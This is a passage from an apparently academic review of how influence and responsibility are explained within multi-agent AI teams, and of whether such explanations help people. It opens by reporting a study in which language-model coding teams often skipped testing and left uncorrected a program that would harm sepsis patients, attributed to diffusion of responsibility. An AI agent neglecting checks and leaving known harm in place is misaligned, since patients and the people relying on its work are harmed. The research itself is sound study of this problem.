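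Their explanation is diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each agent does less about a problem because it regards the problem as someone else's job. To test this, they had another language model read the transcripts and note whether any agent tested the finished program, discovered that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. They then compared runs that were alike in these respects:

| Behaviours taken into account | Single agent's advantage in sepsis cases caught |
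|---|---|
| None | 24.1 points |
| Testing | 18.4 points |
| Testing and discovering harm | 16.8 points |
| Testing, discovering harm and trying to fix it | 3.9 points |

By this calculation, the three behaviours account for 84% of the gap. The gap itself comes from a randomised change, but the agents decided whether to test or fix anything, so a cautious plan early in a run could have led both to more fixes and to a safer program. The model that labelled the transcripts also knew how many cases each program had missed, which could have affected its judgement even though it had to support every label with a quotation. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

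Srinivasan and colleagues also had coders review one another's code, which did not reliably help. When they put one coder in charge of the whole system's safety, the share of sepsis cases that teams caught rose by 26 percentage points on average. Teams with such a lead also tested their programs and discovered harm more often. This supports the researchers' explanation, but the lead could also edit anyone's code, so the improvement may have come from that authority as well as from clearer responsibility. Requiring some teams to test the finished program, without giving any agent extra authority, would help separate these two effects.

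## Do influence explanations help people understand a team?

Researchers can make three different claims about an influence score or graph. The first is that it is faithful, meaning it matches what the team does when an agent's actions change. The second is that people like it. The third is that it helps people predict the team's behaviour or diagnose its faults.

None of these guarantees the others. A table of all 90 pairwise scores for a ten-agent team could be perfectly faithful, and most readers could still learn nothing from it. A graph with an arrow from the toy carrier to the scout would be false, but people who had watched the two go to the same side in run after run might find it convincing.

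Experiments in simulators can test only whether a score is faithful. Heuillet and colleagues describe Shapley values as understandable to researchers and developers, but they ran no tests with people. They also suggest that the general public may see the values as each agent's intrinsic "value", which would be a mistake because the values depend heavily on what absent agents do instead.

### The EMAI survey

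Chen and colleagues asked 36 people to compare explanations from EMAI, their method, with those from other methods. EMAI identifies an agent as important if randomizing its actions changes the team's reward. Participants received some background knowledge and watched replays with the most important agents marked according to each method. They then chose the explanation that fitted their intuition and helped them understand the team's policies. Twenty-seven participants (75%) considered EMAI's explanations closer to human intuition, and 21 (58%) considered them helpful for spotting flaws in the team's strategy. Chen and colleagues conclude that EMAI is better than the other methods for understanding policies.

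The survey supports only the narrower conclusion that most participants preferred EMAI's marks. Participants didn't have to predict what a marked agent would do next, say how the team would manage without it, or find a flaw that the researchers already knew about, so someone who misunderstood the team could have given the same answers as someone who understood it. The survey also compared marked replays only with one another, so it can't show whether marks are better than no marks. The majority was slim, at 21 out of 36, and with a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 42% and 73%.

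Agreement with intuition is an odd goal for an explanation. Most football viewers already assume that the player with the ball matters, so a method that always marked the ball carrier might do well in a survey of such agreement without telling anyone anything new. In the *StarCraft* battle of 27 units against 30, EMAI marked the units on the flanks. Chen and colleagues call the team's strategy less intuitive and hard to spot by watching which units are hitting or being hit. If the marks are right, they are useful because they differ from a viewer's first guess.

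### Predicting what an agent will do next

A study of a single agent offers a better way to measure understanding. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) showed 120 people clips of an agent playing *StarCraft II*. Participants could ask why the agent had or hadn't taken some action. One group received a causal explanation in words and part of a graph showing how an action such as building a supply depot eventually leads to destroying enemy units. Other groups received a more detailed causal explanation, a statement of which variables the action was likely to increase, or no explanation.

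Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. A correct prediction scored 2 points, "I don't know" scored 1 and a wrong prediction scored 0.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Someone who answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored 8, and the group without explanations scored barely higher. People given the simpler causal explanation scored significantly higher than those given the relevant variables or no explanation. People given the detailed version did not, which suggests that adding detail to a graph doesn't necessarily make it more useful.

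Participants' own ratings only partly reflected the improvement. They rated the simpler causal explanation as significantly more complete and satisfying, and better in its level of detail, than the relevant variables. But the groups did not differ significantly in how well they said the explanations helped them understand, or in how much they trusted the agent. Asking people only whether they understood the agent better could have missed the benefit.

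This is only indirect evidence about influence graphs. The arrows in Madumal and colleagues' graph connect quantities in the game, such as supply depots and destroyed units, and the researchers chose the arrows' directions by hand. Participants also saw the graph and the text together, so the text alone may have produced the gain.

### Explaining one driver's reaction to another

Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, come closer to explaining influence between agents. Their method, CEMA, answers questions about a self-driving car in simulated traffic. For example, it might explain a lane change by saying that it will shorten the journey because the vehicle ahead is slowing down. The second half of that answer describes one vehicle's influence on another.

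To find such causes, CEMA goes back to a moment before the decision and simulates 100 ways the traffic could have developed. It then checks which actions of the other vehicles best predict whether the car changes lanes. The method doesn't force each vehicle to act differently in turn, so the influence of two vehicles that react to the same thing could be hard to separate. In four driving scenarios, though, CEMA's answers agreed with explanations written by experts.

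To test CEMA's explanations, Gyevnar and colleagues first asked 54 participants to watch animated scenarios and explain the car's behaviour in their own words. Another 200 participants then rated CEMA's explanations and the best human ones on a five-point scale. They rated CEMA's at least as highly as the human ones, and about 0.2 points higher when the explanations were unlabelled. Participants asked about trust after reading the explanations also reported slightly more trust in self-driving cars than those asked beforehand.

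None of these participants had to predict what the car would do. Greater trust doesn't show understanding either, since a persuasive explanation could raise trust in a dangerous car. The study also concerns one car's decisions among vehicles with their own destinations, rather than a team with a shared goal. It does suggest that people find statements about influence natural when they are in plain words and answer a question someone has asked.

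### Answering questions about a whole team

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) has the closest match to an influence graph, a diagram that summarises a run. Each node is a completed task, labelled with the agents that did it, and an arrow means that one task came before another. If robot 1 puts out a fire and robots 2 and 4 then rescue a victim together, the diagram has an arrow from the fire to the victim.

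Twenty people used these summaries to answer questions about teams of robots, such as which robots were most likely to do a task and whether one task always had to come before another. They answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly, compared with 3.1 when they used a separate flowchart for each robot. Yet they rated the summaries significantly higher than the flowcharts on only one of seven qualities, completeness. As in Madumal and colleagues' study, people did better without noticing much improvement in their understanding.

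Boggess and colleagues converted the diagram into a table of robots and tasks and a list of ordering rules, and participants worked from those instead. The less successful alternative looked more like a graph. The advantage therefore came from information about the team as a whole, and possibly from the plainer format. For influence graphs too, a drawing may not be the best way to present the numbers.

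In a second study, 21 people read explanations written as sentences, for example that task A must be complete, and task B may need to be, before two robots can do task C. They then predicted whether the robots would do a task in a new situation, or what the robots would do next. People did much better with these explanations than with one that merged separate accounts of each robot, and this time they also rated these explanations higher on all seven qualities.

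The word "must" in these explanations is based on the order of events in simulated runs, which can be completely regular without being causal. If the robots always did task A first because they started next to it, the explanation would list A as a condition for C, even though the robots could do C without A. Participants could answer questions about the usual order correctly and still be wrong about what would happen if someone prevented A.

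Both studies also compared one explanation with another, so a poor alternative could account for some of the gap. This is a greater concern for *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers. Its participants answered 3.1 out of 4 questions correctly with the new explanations and 0.6 with the old ones, which covered only the first point of failure in a plan and sometimes left out the need for agents to cooperate.

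Studies of language-model teams have relied more on opinions. In *XAgen* (2025), eight people from the developers' organisation tried a debugging tool on teams that designed web pages or wrote academic text. Of the tool's three features, they liked the flowchart-style view of the logs best, and they said it made the workflow easier to understand. *DiLLS* (2026) asked people to diagnose failures in such teams. Its researchers found it hard to establish which diagnoses were correct, so they asked participants for supporting evidence instead. They had no time to let participants test their diagnoses by changing the system.

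### How people judge who mattered

People who look at an influence graph already have ideas about what makes a team member important. In *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013), 40 participants judged imaginary contestants in a team game. Each contestant had to click on a moving dot a certain number of times. Some teams won only if everyone succeeded, others needed just one success, and the rest had mixed rules.

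Participants first rated how critical one contestant, player A, was to the team before the game. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the predictions of a simple rule. The rule gives full weight to a player whose success is essential, and splits the weight equally among players when any one of them succeeding would be enough.

They then saw the results and rated how responsible player A was. The formula of Chockler and Halpern predicts that responsibility depends on how many other results would have to change before A's own result decided the outcome. This was part of the answer. When A's criticality stayed the same, the average rating rose from 48 when two changes were needed to between 82 and 90 when A's result was already decisive. But ratings also differed when the number of changes was the same and A's criticality was not:

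| Changes needed before A was decisive | Rating when A was less critical | Rating when A was more critical |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 31 | 54 |
| One | 25 | 66 |

Across all the situations, Chockler and Halpern's formula had a correlation of 0.77 with the ratings, the simple rule for criticality had 0.67, and a weighted combination of the two had 0.90.

Criticality sometimes mattered more. Suppose all four players fail. If the team needed only one success, A could have won the game alone, so the formula gives A full responsibility. If the team needed all four, A's success alone would not have changed the result, so the formula gives A a responsibility of only one quarter. Participants nevertheless blamed A more in the second case, where A's job had been essential from the start.

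People also consider how players' contributions combine. Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, found that people assign more blame to a player who failed when a successful teammate's contribution was also needed than when that teammate could have replaced the player. An influence graph doesn't usually show which agents need each other and which can replace each other, so it leaves out information that people use.

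### Where viewers are likely to misread a graph

Lagnado and colleagues studied players who worked separately. They left hierarchies, and teams whose members affect one another, to later research. Their results can't show how people read influence graphs, but they suggest some mistakes readers might make.

A viewer may mistake an agent's share of the credit for how much the team would lose without that agent. Shapley values divide a fixed total among the agents, but people don't treat responsibility this way and will hold several players fully responsible for the same result. In the toy example, the scout's Shapley value is 0.2 when absent agents move at random. A viewer might therefore expect the team's success rate to fall from 90% to 70% if the scout moved at random, but it would fall to 50%.

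Backups could cause a similar confusion. If a team has ten interchangeable scouts and needs only one, the simple rule for criticality makes the carrier ten times as critical as each scout, but the carrier's Shapley value is a hundred times each scout's. Viewers who expect the smaller ratio may conclude that the scouts are idle.

Visible effort can also mislead viewers. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2013), in *Attributing Responsibility*, point out that people sometimes hold individuals responsible even when those individuals' contributions made no relevant difference. In one of their earlier experiments, teams estimated the number of triangles in a picture, and players with larger errors got more blame even when the size of the error didn't affect the result. Similarly, a viewer may credit a busy agent that has no influence and distrust a graph that shows none, or dismiss a motionless agent even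 though its teammates learn something from its stillness.

An arrow may also look like a line in an organisation chart. If viewers think the arrow from the scout to the carrier shows authority, they may expect the carrier to wait for orders when the scout is missing. If they think it shows intention, they may expect the scout to stay visible to the carrier. A human guide hidden behind a wall would step out or call, but the toy scout would go to the crate anyway, because nothing in its policy depends on the carrier.

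Finally, viewers may blame an agent for a failure because a graph marks it as important. *Making a positive difference* (Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan, 2023) reports that judgements of how critical someone is are closely linked to thoughts about responsibility. If a graph marks the scout as important and the team then fails, people may well blame the scout, even in an unlucky run where it did its job and the carrier went the wrong way.

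### A test with known answers

A direct test of whether a graph helps is to ask people to predict what the team will do when one named agent is removed. One group would watch replays, and another would see the same replays and the graph. The researchers would then remove the agent, keep the other policies fixed and rerun the task. With 1,000 reruns, the measured success rate would usually be within about 3 percentage points of the true one, so the correct answers would be known. This would also avoid the difficulty that arose in *DiLLS*.

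The participants would need to know exactly what "removed" means. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, removing the orchestrator lowered success in every team that had one, with Shapley values between −0.16 and −0.34. Swapping the model behind the orchestrator made little difference, with values between −0.04 and +0.03. A participant who correctly predicted the effect of one change could appear to be wrong if the prediction were scored against the other.

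Asking participants whether removing an agent would make the team better or worse would be too easy. Removal reduced success in 91% of the cases that Lu and colleagues examined, so a participant who always answered "worse" would usually be right without looking at the graph. It would be better to ask for the new success rate when the graph shows effects on the outcome, and to ask which teammates would behave differently, and how, when it shows influence on behaviour.

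Some questions should also require predictions that the graph doesn't directly give. If the graph's arrows were measured by making each agent act at random, participants can predict the effect of that change just by reading off a number. Participants who understand the team should also do better at predicting what happens when two agents are missing or when the task starts from an unfamiliar situation.

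A third group could see a graph with its arrows shuffled. If these participants rated their graph as highly as the others did but predicted worse, the ratings would be a poor guide to usefulness. A fourth group could get the correct information as a table or in sentences, since Boggess and colleagues' participants did well with both. The researchers would need about 64 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, whereas Madumal and colleagues had 30 per group.

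The choice of agent also matters. Many people would probably guess from the replays alone that the team could do without the idle apple-gatherer that Heuillet and colleagues removed, so it would make a good practice question. A busy agent that contributes nothing would be a harder case, as would one like the influencer in *Cleanup*, which mostly stood still while another agent used its movements to find apples.
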